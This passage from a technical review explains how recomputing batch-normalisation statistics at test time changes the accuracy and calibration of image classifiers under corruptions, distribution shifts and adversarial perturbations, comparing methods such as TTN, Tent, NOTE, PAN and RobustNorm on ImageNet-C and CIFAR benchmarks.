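With 128 images and $N=128$, the mCE is 61.6, slightly better than the 62.2 that Schneider and colleagues obtained from all 50,000 images with no stored statistics. The difference is larger for a network trained to resist noise, which scores 51.9 with 64 images and $N=128$ but 53.6 after full adaptation. The theory cannot explain why a mixture beats a near-perfect estimate of the true test statistics, because its bound treats those statistics as ideal. Keeping some influence from training seems to help for a reason other than sampling noise.

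### Gains on ImageNet-C

Full adaptation, which uses every image of one corruption and severity, lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised its average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. Adapting on eight images gave an mCE of 65.0, and adapting on a single image gave 71.4. For these small batches, Schneider and colleagues tuned $N$ on the benchmark's four spare corruptions rather than the test corruptions.

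The gain extended beyond ResNet-50. They adapted 25 pretrained networks from a public library, including DenseNets, VGG networks and small models for mobile phones, using 2,000 images at a time and no stored statistics. Every family improved, typically by about 10 points of mCE.

Adaptation also helped networks that other researchers had already trained for robustness to corruption. The next table gives the mCE of several such networks. All are ResNet-50s except the last, which is a larger ResNeXt-101.

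| Training | No adaptation | 8 images | Full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Stylised images | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| Adversarial noise | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix, ResNeXt-101 | 44.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 |

AugMix and DeepAugment are ways of altering the training images. After full adaptation, the standard ResNet-50 had a lower mCE than the unadapted networks trained with stylised images, adversarial noise or AugMix. Combining adaptation with such training worked better than either alone. But adaptation usually lowered mCE less in the more robust networks, by 6.6 points for the ResNeXt-101 compared with 14.5 for the standard ResNet-50, so the two approaches seem to correct some of the same errors. The network trained with AugMix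 was an exception and improved almost as much as the standard one.

These scores are not directly comparable with ordinary ImageNet-C results. Under the usual rules, a network is given one image at a time and no information about the corruption. Adaptation requires several images with the same corruption, such as those a car's camera might record in a sandstorm. Schneider and colleagues therefore propose reporting adapted scores alongside the usual ones.

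### Adapting once with 32 images

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, tested the same idea independently of Schneider's group. This paper is separate from their work on adversarial vulnerability. For each corruption and severity, they completely replaced the running statistics with those of one random batch of 32 images and used the new values for the whole test set. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%, and its mCE fell from 76.7 to 64.9.

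The difference between 48.7% and Schneider's 50.7% comes almost entirely from the number of images. With 32 images and $N=1$, which is close to full replacement, Schneider and colleagues measured an mCE of 64.5, practically the same as Benz's 64.9. The results agree even though each batch in Schneider's test supplied its own statistics, whereas nearly all the images in Benz's test played no part in computing them. The benefit therefore does not depend on including an image in the batch used to normalise it.

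Benz and colleagues describe the mean and variance of a channel as the style of a batch, as opposed to its content. In one layer of a ResNet-50, they found that these statistics were very similar across different clean batches but differed more between clean and noisy batches, even when the batches contained the same pictures. This agrees with the pilot experiment on AdaBN.

They also tried replacing only the mean or only the variance. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 37.2% with a new mean and the old variance, and 34.2% with a new variance and the old mean. Both are below the 39.2% without adaptation, so the two corrections work only together there. On CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, changing the variance alone raised a ResNet-20's accuracy from 68.2% to 79.3%, more than the 73.0% from changing both. In the deeper ResNet-56, the two versions were almost equal, at 81.6% and 81.4%.

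Updating the early layers gives most of the improvement. When Benz and colleagues updated the statistics in only the first third of ResNet-56, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 70.7% to 80.9%, almost as high as with every layer updated. Updating only the last third gave 70.9%. A correction near the input also brings the inputs of all later layers closer to what they were in training, but a correction near the output leaves the earlier layers processing badly scaled activations.

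Adaptation lowered accuracy on some CIFAR-10-C corruptions. At middle severity, it raised ResNet-20's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 33.4% to 62.3%, but lowered accuracy on brightened images from 90.4% to 82.6% and on JPEG-compressed images from 76.1% to 68.8%. The network had little to gain on brightness, since a copy trained on brightened images reached only 91.6%. In such cases, errors in statistics from 32 small images can outweigh the benefit of correcting a slight shift. Schneider and colleagues, who used the full test sets on ImageNet-C, found that adaptation reduced ResNet-50's error on every corruption.

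Recomputing the statistics made adversarially trained networks much more accurate on ImageNet-C. One ResNet-50, trained against an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0, rose from 31.1% to 46.9%, nearly matching the standard network with recomputed statistics. Much of its poor initial accuracy may therefore come from using running statistics computed on adversarial images.

### Confidence as well as accuracy

A network often makes more errors on corrupted images without becoming much less confident. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, tested whether new statistics also reduce this overconfidence. Prediction-time batch normalisation is their name for full replacement, with fresh statistics for every batch. They point out that many deployed systems already process images in batches for speed, so the necessary data are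 often already available.

With this method, a ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 60.3 on ImageNet-C, two points better than Schneider's full adaptation. However, differences this small between results from different research groups mean little on this benchmark.

To measure confidence, Nado and colleagues used the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the predictions into $K$ bins by the probability that the network gave to its chosen class, and then compared that probability with the share of correct answers:

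$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{B_k}{M}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_k - \mathrm{conf}_k\bigr| ,$$

where $B_k$ is the number of predictions in bin $k$, $M$ is the total number, and $\mathrm{acc}_k$ and $\mathrm{conf}_k$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. If a network is 90% confident about a group of images and classifies 60% of them correctly, that group has an error of 0.3. A network can score well on ECE by being uncertain about everything and guessing, so they also reported the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

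Recomputing the statistics improved accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and slowed the decline on a corrupted set of advertising data. A batch of 100 images gave most of the benefit. Nado and colleagues also computed statistics from the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches, which reduced performance only slightly. This matches Benz's result and removes one practical objection to the method, that an image's classification depends on the other images in its batch.

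Nado and colleagues argue that corruption pushes many activations outside the range that the later layers received in training, where the network's behaviour is unpredictable. Recomputing the statistics brings the activations back into range. They found that the activations then tend to fall where the network is uncertain, which is appropriate for a damaged image, rather than where it is confidently wrong, but they do not prove that this must happen.

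Two further experiments indicate which layers need the correction. Replacing the statistics of only the last BN layer made the network worse than replacing none, in line with Benz's finding about early layers. But a ResNet-20 rebuilt with just one BN layer, immediately before the final classification step, kept most of the improvement in calibration. That network had no earlier BN layers whose stale statistics could distort the activations.

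### Do useful features survive corruption?

Corruption could harm a network by destroying the patterns it relies on, or by leaving them in place but changing the mean and variance of the channels that detect them. Recomputing the statistics can repair only the second kind of harm, because it leaves every filter unchanged. Schneider and colleagues conclude from their results that the features are still present in the corrupted images, and that the shift in means and variances can explain most of the lost accuracy.

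Some useful features must survive corruption, since a network cannot recover accuracy from patterns that no longer exist. The claim about "most" of the loss is harder to defend. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.1% on clean images to 39.2% on corrupted ones, and full adaptation raises it to 50.7%. Correcting the means and variances therefore recovers 11.5 of the 36.9 points lost, or slightly less than a third. In Benz's experiment with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, adaptation raised the standard network's accuracy from 33.4% to 62.3%. A network trained on that noise reached 87.6%, so adaptation closed only about half of the gap.

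Besides destroying features, a corruption can change how channels vary together, which a separate correction for each channel cannot undo. This may account for some of the remaining loss. Nado and colleagues found that adaptation moved the covariances of the activations closer to their training values but did not fully restore them.

As further evidence, Schneider and colleagues measured how far each corruption moves the statistics. For one channel they used the Wasserstein distance in units of the stored standard deviation,

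$$\widetilde W_2^2 = \left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}-1\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\mu_t-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}\right)^2 ,$$

which is 5 for the channel in the worked example. Averaged across the network's layers, this distance correlated with the error rate, and within a family of corruptions the relation was close to linear. An engineer could thus estimate the error on a new corruption without any labels. They tested this by fitting a line to the five severities of a spare corruption and predicting the error for the other corruptions in its family. The predictions missed by 5.8 percentage points on average for noise, and by about 11 for blur and weather.

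This correlation is weak evidence about the cause. A more severe corruption moves the statistics further and removes more detail, so distance and error would rise together even if the lost detail caused all the additional errors. The distance also predicted the errors of networks that already had the correct statistics. These networks no longer had the original mismatch in means and variances, so the distance must also reflect other kinds of damage.

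If stale statistics were the only reason that corruption causes errors, networks without BN should be robust, because they store no such statistics. Schneider and colleagues trained ResNets with group normalisation and with Fixup initialisation instead of BN, and measured their mCE on ImageNet-C.

| | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN, stored statistics | 76.7 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
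| Group normalisation | 72.4 | 67.6 | 65.4 |
| Fixup | 72.0 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| BN, full adaptation | 62.2 | 59.1 | 58.0 |

Both alternatives did somewhat better than BN with stored statistics, though only by about one point for ResNet-101, and much worse than adapted BN. Schneider and colleagues infer that corruption shifts the activations in every network. BN captures this shift in a few statistics that are easy to replace, but other networks have no such statistics, so the shift reaches the weights' inputs uncorrected.

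The comparison favours BN in one respect, because the adapted networks used a whole test set to adjust to the corruption, while the others processed one image at a time. The advantage nearly disappears when BN adapts to a single image. In that setting a ResNet-50 with BN scored 71.4, against 72.4 for group normalisation and 72.0 for Fixup. So BN's strength on this benchmark is how easily it can use additional images.

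Group normalisation already recomputes its statistics for each image but does not correct the shift by itself, probably because it pools several channels. If fog raises the activations in one channel and lowers them in another in the same group, the group's mean may hardly change, and the shift in each channel remains.

Benz and colleagues found a similar order on ImageNet-C in networks they had trained themselves. ResNet-50 reached 43.6% with group normalisation, 40.2% with unadapted BN and 34.4% with instance normalisation. On CIFAR-10-C, however, instance normalisation reached 83.2%, within a tenth of a point of adapted BN. Normalising each channel of each image separately removes most of a corruption's effect on style, but on ImageNet it seems to also remove information the network needs to distinguish 1,000 classes.

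### Test-time adaptation in 2026

The scores from 2020 are now out of date, and test-time adaptation has become a research field of its own. Most methods do more than recompute the statistics. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) describes the most common approach as updating some of the network's weights during use, typically the scale and offset of the normalisation layers. Without labels, such a method may adjust these weights by gradient descent to make the network's predictions more confident.

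Many recent experiments no longer use BN. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) tests its method on ImageNet-C using a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and a vision transformer with layer normalisation. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) also reports results for a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. These networks have no running statistics to recompute, so AdaBN does not apply to them, but methods that adjust the scale and offset do.

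The tests have also become harder. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) includes "wild" conditions in which images arrive one at a time, several corruptions occur together or some classes dominate the stream. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeats the standard sequence of corruptions 20 times to test whether a method remains stable over long use. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) surveys this kind of continual adaptation. Simply recomputing the statistics for each batch cannot drift over time, because it changes no weights and carries nothing over between batches.

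No current score can be compared directly with the 62.2 of 2020, because the measures have changed. Sreeram and colleagues quote an accuracy of 18% for an unadapted ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, less than half of Schneider's 39.2%. This is probably because newer papers often use only the highest severity, as *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* does, while Schneider's figure averages all five severity levels.

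Rankings also depend on how much time a method may take. In conventional tests, the next batch arrives only after the method has finished adapting. Sreeram and colleagues compared nine methods on ImageNet-C under 16 kinds of time pressure, such as fixed deadlines or limited computation, for each of the 15 corruptions. CMF, which won most often without time limits, lost 211 of the 240 timed comparisons. If a slow method misses half of the incoming batches, it must be twice as accurate as the unadapted network on the rest to match it overall. They cite earlier work in which simple, fast methods overtook more elaborate ones under such limits. Recomputing BN statistics needs no gradients and only one pass through the network, so it should lose little under time pressure, provided that the images in a batch share a corruption and nobody has tampered with them.

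## When recomputed statistics do not help

Recomputing the normalisation statistics gives each channel one new mean and one new variance, so it can correct only one kind of change. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, write that change as

$$\hat{x} = a\,x + b ,$$

where $x$ is an activation on the original image, $\hat{x}$ is the same activation after the shift, and $a$ is positive. Each channel can have its own $a$ and $b$, but they must be the same for every image and every position within the image. The new statistics then undo the shift exactly. Tests that use one corruption at one severity come fairly close to this condition, but many realistic conditions do not.

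### Several corruptions in one batch

Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C so that each batch mixed corruptions and severities. They also tested two datasets without synthetic corruptions: ObjectNet, a set of object photographs that shares 109 classes with ImageNet, and ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives the percentage error rates of ResNet-50 networks.

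| | BN, stored statistics | BN, recomputed statistics | Group normalisation | Fixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled ImageNet-C | 61.1 | 60.9 | 57.3 | 56.8 |
| ObjectNet | 78.2 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 65.0 |

On the shuffled images, recomputing the statistics made almost no difference. Suppose half the images in a batch are too bright, which raises a channel's values by 2, and the other half are too dark, which lowers them by 2. The batch mean stays the same, but the variance grows by 4. Normalising with these statistics removes neither shift, and it shrinks the differences between images on which the next layer depends.

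When each batch mixes corruptions, group normalisation and Fixup beat adapted BN by about 4 points, whereas adapted BN was well ahead of both when each batch held a single corruption. Both networks were already more robust than unadapted BN on the ordinary benchmark, and shuffling cancels the benefit that BN gets from adaptation. Group normalisation computes its statistics for each image separately, so mixing does not affect them, but this does not explain its lead, because Fixup did slightly better without normalising at all.

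Statistics computed on the wrong corruption can give lower accuracy than the stored ones. Rezaei and Norouzzadeh (2023), in *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness*, computed statistics on one corruption and tested them on the others. Accuracy often fell well below that of the unadapted network, except between similar corruptions, such as the different kinds of noise.

The shift can also vary within an image. Suppose a channel has two positions. The left value is 6 for one class and 2 for the other, the right value is always 4, and the classifier compares the left value with a threshold of 4. Over both classes, the channel has a mean of 4 and a variance of 2. If a black border sets the right value to 0, the left value still separates the classes, but the mean drops to 2 and the variance rises to 6. Restoring the old mean and variance changes the left values from 6 and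 2 to about 6.3 and 4, which puts the second class on the threshold.

This example is adapted from Burns and Steinhardt, who tested the effect by blacking out all but the central quarter of each image. Recomputing the statistics lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

### Changes of content

ObjectNet and ImageNet-R differ from ImageNet in more than the means and variances of the activations. On ImageNet-R, new statistics lowered the ResNet-50's error by 3.9 points, but it still misclassified three images in five. Schneider and colleagues also adapted seven more robust networks, which lowered their error by between 1.8 and 5.3 points. The best network's error fell from 47.9% to 44.0%. On ObjectNet the gain was smaller, and adapted BN stayed about 5 points behind group normalisation. On ImageNet-A, a set of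 unmodified photographs that ordinary ResNet-50s classify no better than chance, the error stayed above 99%. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the main problem on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A is the networks' learned features.

Burns and Steinhardt suggest that this pattern arises because ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture and style. Their activations mostly reflect these properties, so new statistics mostly correct changes in them. Suppose green is evidence for a frog. If every picture turns greener, a slightly green picture should no longer count as evidence, and subtracting the new, higher mean has this effect. If a chair is lying on its side, by contrast, different patterns appear in different places, and no single $a$ and $b$ can describe the change.

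On ImageNetV2, which repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs, recomputing the batch normalisation statistics lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 60.9%. On Stylized ImageNet, which changes the texture and style of the pictures, it raised accuracy from 7.1% to 10.2%. This is a relative gain of 43%, as Burns and Steinhardt point out, but the network still misclassified about nine in ten images. Calibration on Stylized ImageNet improved more than accuracy, as expected calibration error fell from 30.9% to 12.9%.

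Part of the loss on ImageNetV2 comes from the random cropping used in training. Recomputing the statistics on *clean* CIFAR-10 test images also reduced accuracy, from 94.8% to 92.8%. Random cropping had added black edges to many training images, which produced a spike of activations in some channels. The test images had no such edges, so their means were lower. This difference was harmless, but normalising with the lower means raised all the other activations. When Burns and Steinhardt applied the training crops while collecting the statistics, accuracy returned to 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and reached 63.8% on ImageNetV2. The same change lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 46.9% to 43.3%, so it isn't a safe default.

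### Networks pre-trained on very large datasets

Adaptation may also fail to help because there is nothing left for it to correct. Schneider and colleagues tested three ResNeXt-101 networks on ImageNet-C. Adaptation improved the mCE of the network trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. A network of the same size, trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram images and then on ImageNet, barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6. The largest network, with the same pre-training, got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3.

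They suggest that training on so much data removes the shift in means and variances between clean and corrupted images. Robustness alone does not explain the lack of gain, because the ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix started at 44.5, lower than either Instagram network, and still improved to 38.0. However, three networks are weak evidence, and only the two of equal size isolate the effect of the data. A more direct test would measure how far each corruption shifts these statistics inside the pre-trained networks.

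An adaptation method that improves *ImageNet-C* results on a standard ResNet-50 may not improve them on the network an engineer would use in practice. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) therefore recommends testing adaptation methods on the most robust models available.

### Small batches

The earlier ImageNet-C results showed that a few images give poor estimates unless the layer also uses its stored statistics. In *TTN*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly error rises as batches shrink, using a WideResNet on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity of each corruption. The table gives error rates in per cent by batch size. Tent, in the last two rows, also retrains the scale and offset.

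| Batch size | 200 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored statistics | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Test batch only | 14.5 | 15.0 | 17.1 | 26.3 | 35.7 | 90.0 |
| Schneider's mixing | 12.2 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 14.5 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| TTN | 11.7 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 18.0 |
| Tent | 12.1 | 14.8 | 16.9 | 25.6 | 35.7 | 90.0 |
| Tent with TTN | 11.3 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 17.9 |

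With four images, the batch's own statistics were already worse than the stored ones. With one image, the error was 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. For a single image, BN performs the same calculation as instance normalisation. The networks that Benz and colleagues trained with instance normalisation did well on CIFAR-10-C, so the calculation is not harmful in itself, but Lim's network had learned its weights with statistics from whole batches.

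TTN, short for test-time normalisation, mixes stored and batch statistics with a separate weight $\alpha$ for every channel. (It keeps the term for the difference between the two means, which Schneider's formula leaves out.) The idea is to replace the statistics only where a shift matters. To find those channels before deployment, Lim and colleagues take labelled training images and make an altered copy of each. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the scale and offset for both versions. If $s_\gamma$ and $s_\beta$ are the average cosine similarities between the two sets of gradients, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the network, the channel's sensitivity is

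$$d = 1 - \tfrac12\,(s_\gamma + s_\beta).$$

The starting value of $\alpha$ is $d^2$, so sensitive channels rely more on the test batch. A short training phase then adjusts $\alpha$ on altered training images, with a penalty for moving far from that value. The network's other weights stay fixed.

For batches of four or more, TTN had the lowest error of the methods that change only the statistics, but simple mixing did better on single images. The difference was large on CIFAR-100-C, where TTN had 57.7% error on single images, compared with 44.0% for simple mixing and 46.8% for stored statistics. This may be because TTN uses the same $\alpha$ for every batch size after training, although statistics from one image are much less reliable than statistics from 200. TTN also needs labelled training data, unlike simple mixing.

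### Batches dominated by one class

A large batch can still give misleading statistics if it contains the wrong mix of classes. Shuffling the images avoids this, but a live stream cannot be shuffled, and consecutive camera frames often show the same object.

Suppose a channel's activations average 2 for cat images and −2 for dog images, with a variance of 1 within each class. The training set had equal numbers of each, so the stored mean is 0, and the classifier labels positive values "cat" and negative values "dog". The table shows what happens to the dog images if the layer subtracts the batch mean instead of the stored mean.

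| Share of dogs in the batch | Batch mean | Average dog after subtraction | Dogs classified as cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0 | −2 | 2% |
| Seven eighths | −1.5 | −0.5 | 31% |
| All | −2 | 0 | 50% |

In a batch of dogs, the average of −2 is the signal that identifies them, and subtracting the mean removes it. Dividing by the standard deviation afterwards doesn't change any signs, so it cannot help. This happens even when the images are not corrupted. Burns and Steinhardt use the seven-eighths case to explain why adaptation fails when the class proportions change.

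Adapting a network to corrupted images can work poorly when those images come from only a few classes. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 83.6% when the images came from all ten classes and fell below 50% when they came from one, with the network still free to choose any of the ten. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) also names the variety of classes within a batch as a potentially critical factor.

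One remedy is to keep the stored statistics in the late layers. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which occur in every class, while late layers respond to patterns specific to particular classes. When Burns and Steinhardt kept the stored statistics in the last 16 of 37 BN layers, accuracy stayed high even with a single class. Keeping them in the first layers instead did not help. The remedy should lose little accuracy on ordinary batches, because Benz and colleagues found that updating the first third of a network gave almost all of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C.

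Another method, NOTE, compares each image's own statistics with the stored ones and adjusts the normalisation only if the image appears to come from a different distribution. It also keeps a small memory of recent images, balanced across the classes the network has predicted, and updates the stored statistics from this memory rather than from the latest batch.

Camuffo, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Model Robustness to Input Corruptions by Per-corruption Adaptation of Normalization Statistics*, quote results from the paper that introduced NOTE. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 reached 78.9% accuracy with NOTE, 57.7% without adaptation and 26.6% with recomputed batch statistics. They do not state the order of the images, but the last figure is so low that the images were almost certainly sorted by class. On CIFAR-100-C, recomputing gave 35.0%, slightly above the 33.4% without adaptation,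 and NOTE gave 53.0%. Recomputing may have done less harm there because CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, against 1,000 in CIFAR-10, so a sorted stream reaches new classes sooner.

### Retraining the scale and offset

Tent normalises each test batch with the batch's own statistics and also retrains the scale and offset. Its loss, which falls as the predictions become more confident, is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities $p_k$,

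$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. The loss uses no labels, so it is just as low for a confident mistake as for an equally confident correct prediction. A network could reduce the loss to zero by assigning every image to the same class with probability 1.

In Lim's experiments with batches of 200 images, Tent lowered the error from 14.5% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 39.3% to 35.5% on CIFAR-100-C. With batches of 64, the gain on CIFAR-10-C shrank to less than a percentage point, and with single images Tent performed at chance level. Combining Tent with TTN's statistics removed most of this weakness, which suggests that the normalisation statistics contributed more to it than the entropy loss did. *Learning to Adapt to Online Streams with Distribution Shifts* (2023) also found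 that Tent needs large batches and does much worse when the type of shift changes quickly, probably because one batch then contains several types.

Camuffo and colleagues report an mCE of 94.3 for a ResNet-50 with Tent on ImageNet-C, compared with 80.6 without adaptation and 70.9 with recomputed statistics alone, so the harm came from Tent's gradient steps. Poor settings could be responsible, since *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* finds that the result depends crucially on the learning rate and the length of adaptation, and that well-tuned simple methods can match elaborate ones. But good settings are hard to find without labels. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), a benchmark of ten methods, showed that choosing settings is extremely difficult because online adaptation depends on the batches that arrive. Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation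 of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tested several ways of choosing settings without labels. The only strategies that worked consistently used some labelled test images or the original training data. The only method that was robust to the choice of settings resets the network to its initial state at every step.

SAR, a method from 2023, is designed to stabilise entropy minimisation. It discards test images that produce large gradients and looks for weights around which the loss stays flat. Its developers found that networks with group or layer normalisation adapt more stably than networks with BN, because their statistics do not depend on the batch. In Camuffo's comparison on a ResNet-50 with BN, SAR's safeguards prevented Tent's losses, but its mCE of 80.5 was practically the same as with no adaptation.

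Networks without BN have their own difficulties. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) tested adaptation methods on vision transformers and found that the transformers were more resilient to many shifts, but many of the methods still relied on large batches. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* reports that the best weights to retrain also depend on the architecture, with the scale and offset working best for convolutional networks and the full set of weights for vision transformers.

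The timed tests by Sreeram and colleagues showed that speed is also a constraint. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* also counted adaptation time and found that SHOT, a simpler method from 2020, outperformed SAR.

### Separate statistics for each corruption

The methods so far use one set of parameters for all incoming images. *Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) criticises this for ignoring differences between batches, and also considers batches in which a few images come from a very different distribution. An engineer who knows the likely corruptions in advance can also store a set of BN statistics for each corruption and select the matching set for each image.

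Rezaei and Norouzzadeh identify the corruption from an image's Fourier spectrum, which measures how much of the image consists of coarse and fine patterns. Noise adds fine detail, and blur removes it. They divide the spectrum by the average spectrum of clean images, take a logarithm to limit extreme values, and pass the result to a small classifier with 16 outputs, 15 for corruptions and one for clean images. They then use a lookup table to find the statistics for the predicted class.

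The classifier identified the corruption type correctly for only 49% of images on CIFAR-10-C and 66% on ImageNet-C. This was still enough to raise accuracy on corrupted images by about 8 and 4 percentage points respectively, while accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell by less than a point. Many of the mistakes confused one kind of noise with another, which does little damage because the statistics for the two kinds are similar.

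They also compared the lookup table with continuous recomputation on a stream of images whose corruption changed at random. Each batch had 16 images with the same corruption, and the recomputed statistics came from the last ten batches. Recomputation did better only when a corruption lasted for 32 batches, or 512 images, and only for one CIFAR-10 network and two ImageNet networks. A camera in a long sandstorm might meet this condition, but a hospital system that receives unrelated scans would not.

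PAN, proposed by Camuffo and colleagues, replaces the Fourier classifier with a small convolutional network and keeps updating each stored set during use. It lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 66.0. The extra sets take little memory, which suits robots and other small devices. A ResNet-50's BN parameters occupy 0.2 of its roughly 98 megabytes, so 15 sets would need about 3 megabytes.

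On VizWiz, a collection of photographs with natural faults such as blur, darkness and poor framing, PAN raised average accuracy from 39.1% to 43.8%, while recomputing the statistics for each batch lowered it to 27.7%. Recomputing also lowered accuracy on the clean VizWiz photographs, from 42.8% to 32.9%, so the faults cannot account for the drop. One possible cause is the mix of classes in each batch. PAN improved accuracy on the clean photographs by 5 points, so its benefit does not come only from correcting faults.

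Both methods need example images of every corruption they must recognise. Their ImageNet-C scores therefore don't measure performance on unseen corruptions, which is what Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the benchmark to test. An engineer who has example images of the corruptions could also train the whole network on them. In Camuffo's comparison, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached an mCE of 61.4 without adaptation, better than PAN's 66.0, but this required retraining the network.

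## Adversarial inputs and statistics taken from the test batch

The corruption tests assume that nobody chose the test images to cause errors. When an attacker chooses some of them, recomputing the statistics could help by correcting shifts in the means and variances, if adversarial changes cause such shifts as fog and noise do. It could also do harm, because each prediction then depends on the other images in the batch, some of which may come from the attacker.

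### Do new statistics undo an attack?

In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae altered the CIFAR-10 validation images with PGD, passed them through a trained ResNet-20, and compared each channel's batch statistics with its running statistics. The two differed, and the differences in each channel tended to be similar from batch to batch. They then normalised batches of 128 attacked images with each batch's own statistics and changed nothing else. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a ResNet-20 on the other datasets.

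| | Clean, running statistics | Clean, batch statistics | PGD, running statistics | PGD, batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 99.1 | 7.7 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 23.1 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.9 | 58.7 | 7.3 | 18.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 63.5 | 4.4 | 19.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the gain was 26 points for a ResNet-50 but only 4 for VGG-16. It was also smaller after adversarial training, as one would expect if the running statistics then come partly from adversarial images.

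Awais and colleagues conclude that inaccurate running statistics cause BN's vulnerability, but they do not state whether the network used running or batch statistics when PGD attacked it. If it used running statistics, the images were tuned to a slightly different network from the one that classified them, and part of the gain comes from that mismatch. Walter's experiment also supports the mismatch explanation, since recomputing the statistics on adversarial images gave no robustness there, though the attack had a larger budget.

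Their other evidence is that networks without running statistics did better under PGD, at 30.1% for layer normalisation and 39.0% for Fixup, against 23.8% for BN. This is hard to reconcile with Benz and colleagues' finding that other normalisation layers also increase vulnerability. Every image in these batches was also adversarial. In practice, recomputing the statistics would correct very little if a batch had one adversarial image and 127 clean ones, because the one image would barely change them.

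### RobustNorm

Awais and colleagues also designed a replacement for BN, called RobustNorm. It divides by a power of the range $r$, the difference between the largest and smallest activation in the batch:

$$y = \frac{x-\mu}{r^{\,p}}, \qquad p = 0.2 .$$

RobustNorm uses the range partly because earlier work had linked robustness to the removal of outlying activations. It divides by the range raised to the power 0.2, which corrects only weakly for changes in scale. If every activation in a channel moves twice as far from the mean, BN's output stays the same, but RobustNorm's grows by a factor of $2/2^{0.2} \approx 1.74$. A second version uses the stored mean, which helps with small batches, but still takes the range from the test images.

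Under PGD on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-38 reached 72.3% accuracy with RobustNorm and 20.8% with BN. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 reached 20.5% with RobustNorm and 4.4% with BN, but RobustNorm lowered clean accuracy by about one point. BN reached 19.0% when it used batch statistics, only slightly below RobustNorm's 20.5%.

The CIFAR-10 figure is probably too high. The same ResNet-38 was only 29.2% accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack. This attack balances the size of the change against the attack's success and does not enforce PGD's fixed budget, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, a gap of 43 points suggests that PGD missed many adversarial examples. Awais and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and again do not state whether the attacker took the test-time statistics into account.

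### Adaptation after adversarial training

Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier*, gave their attacker more information. They recomputed the statistics of two adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50s, one trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255 and the other against $\ell_2$ changes of up to 3. Under a 100-step PGD attack on 2,000 images, recomputing the statistics raised the first network's accuracy from 34.2% to 41.1% and the second's from 35.4% to 37.0%. The second gain is not much larger than the sampling error of about one point.

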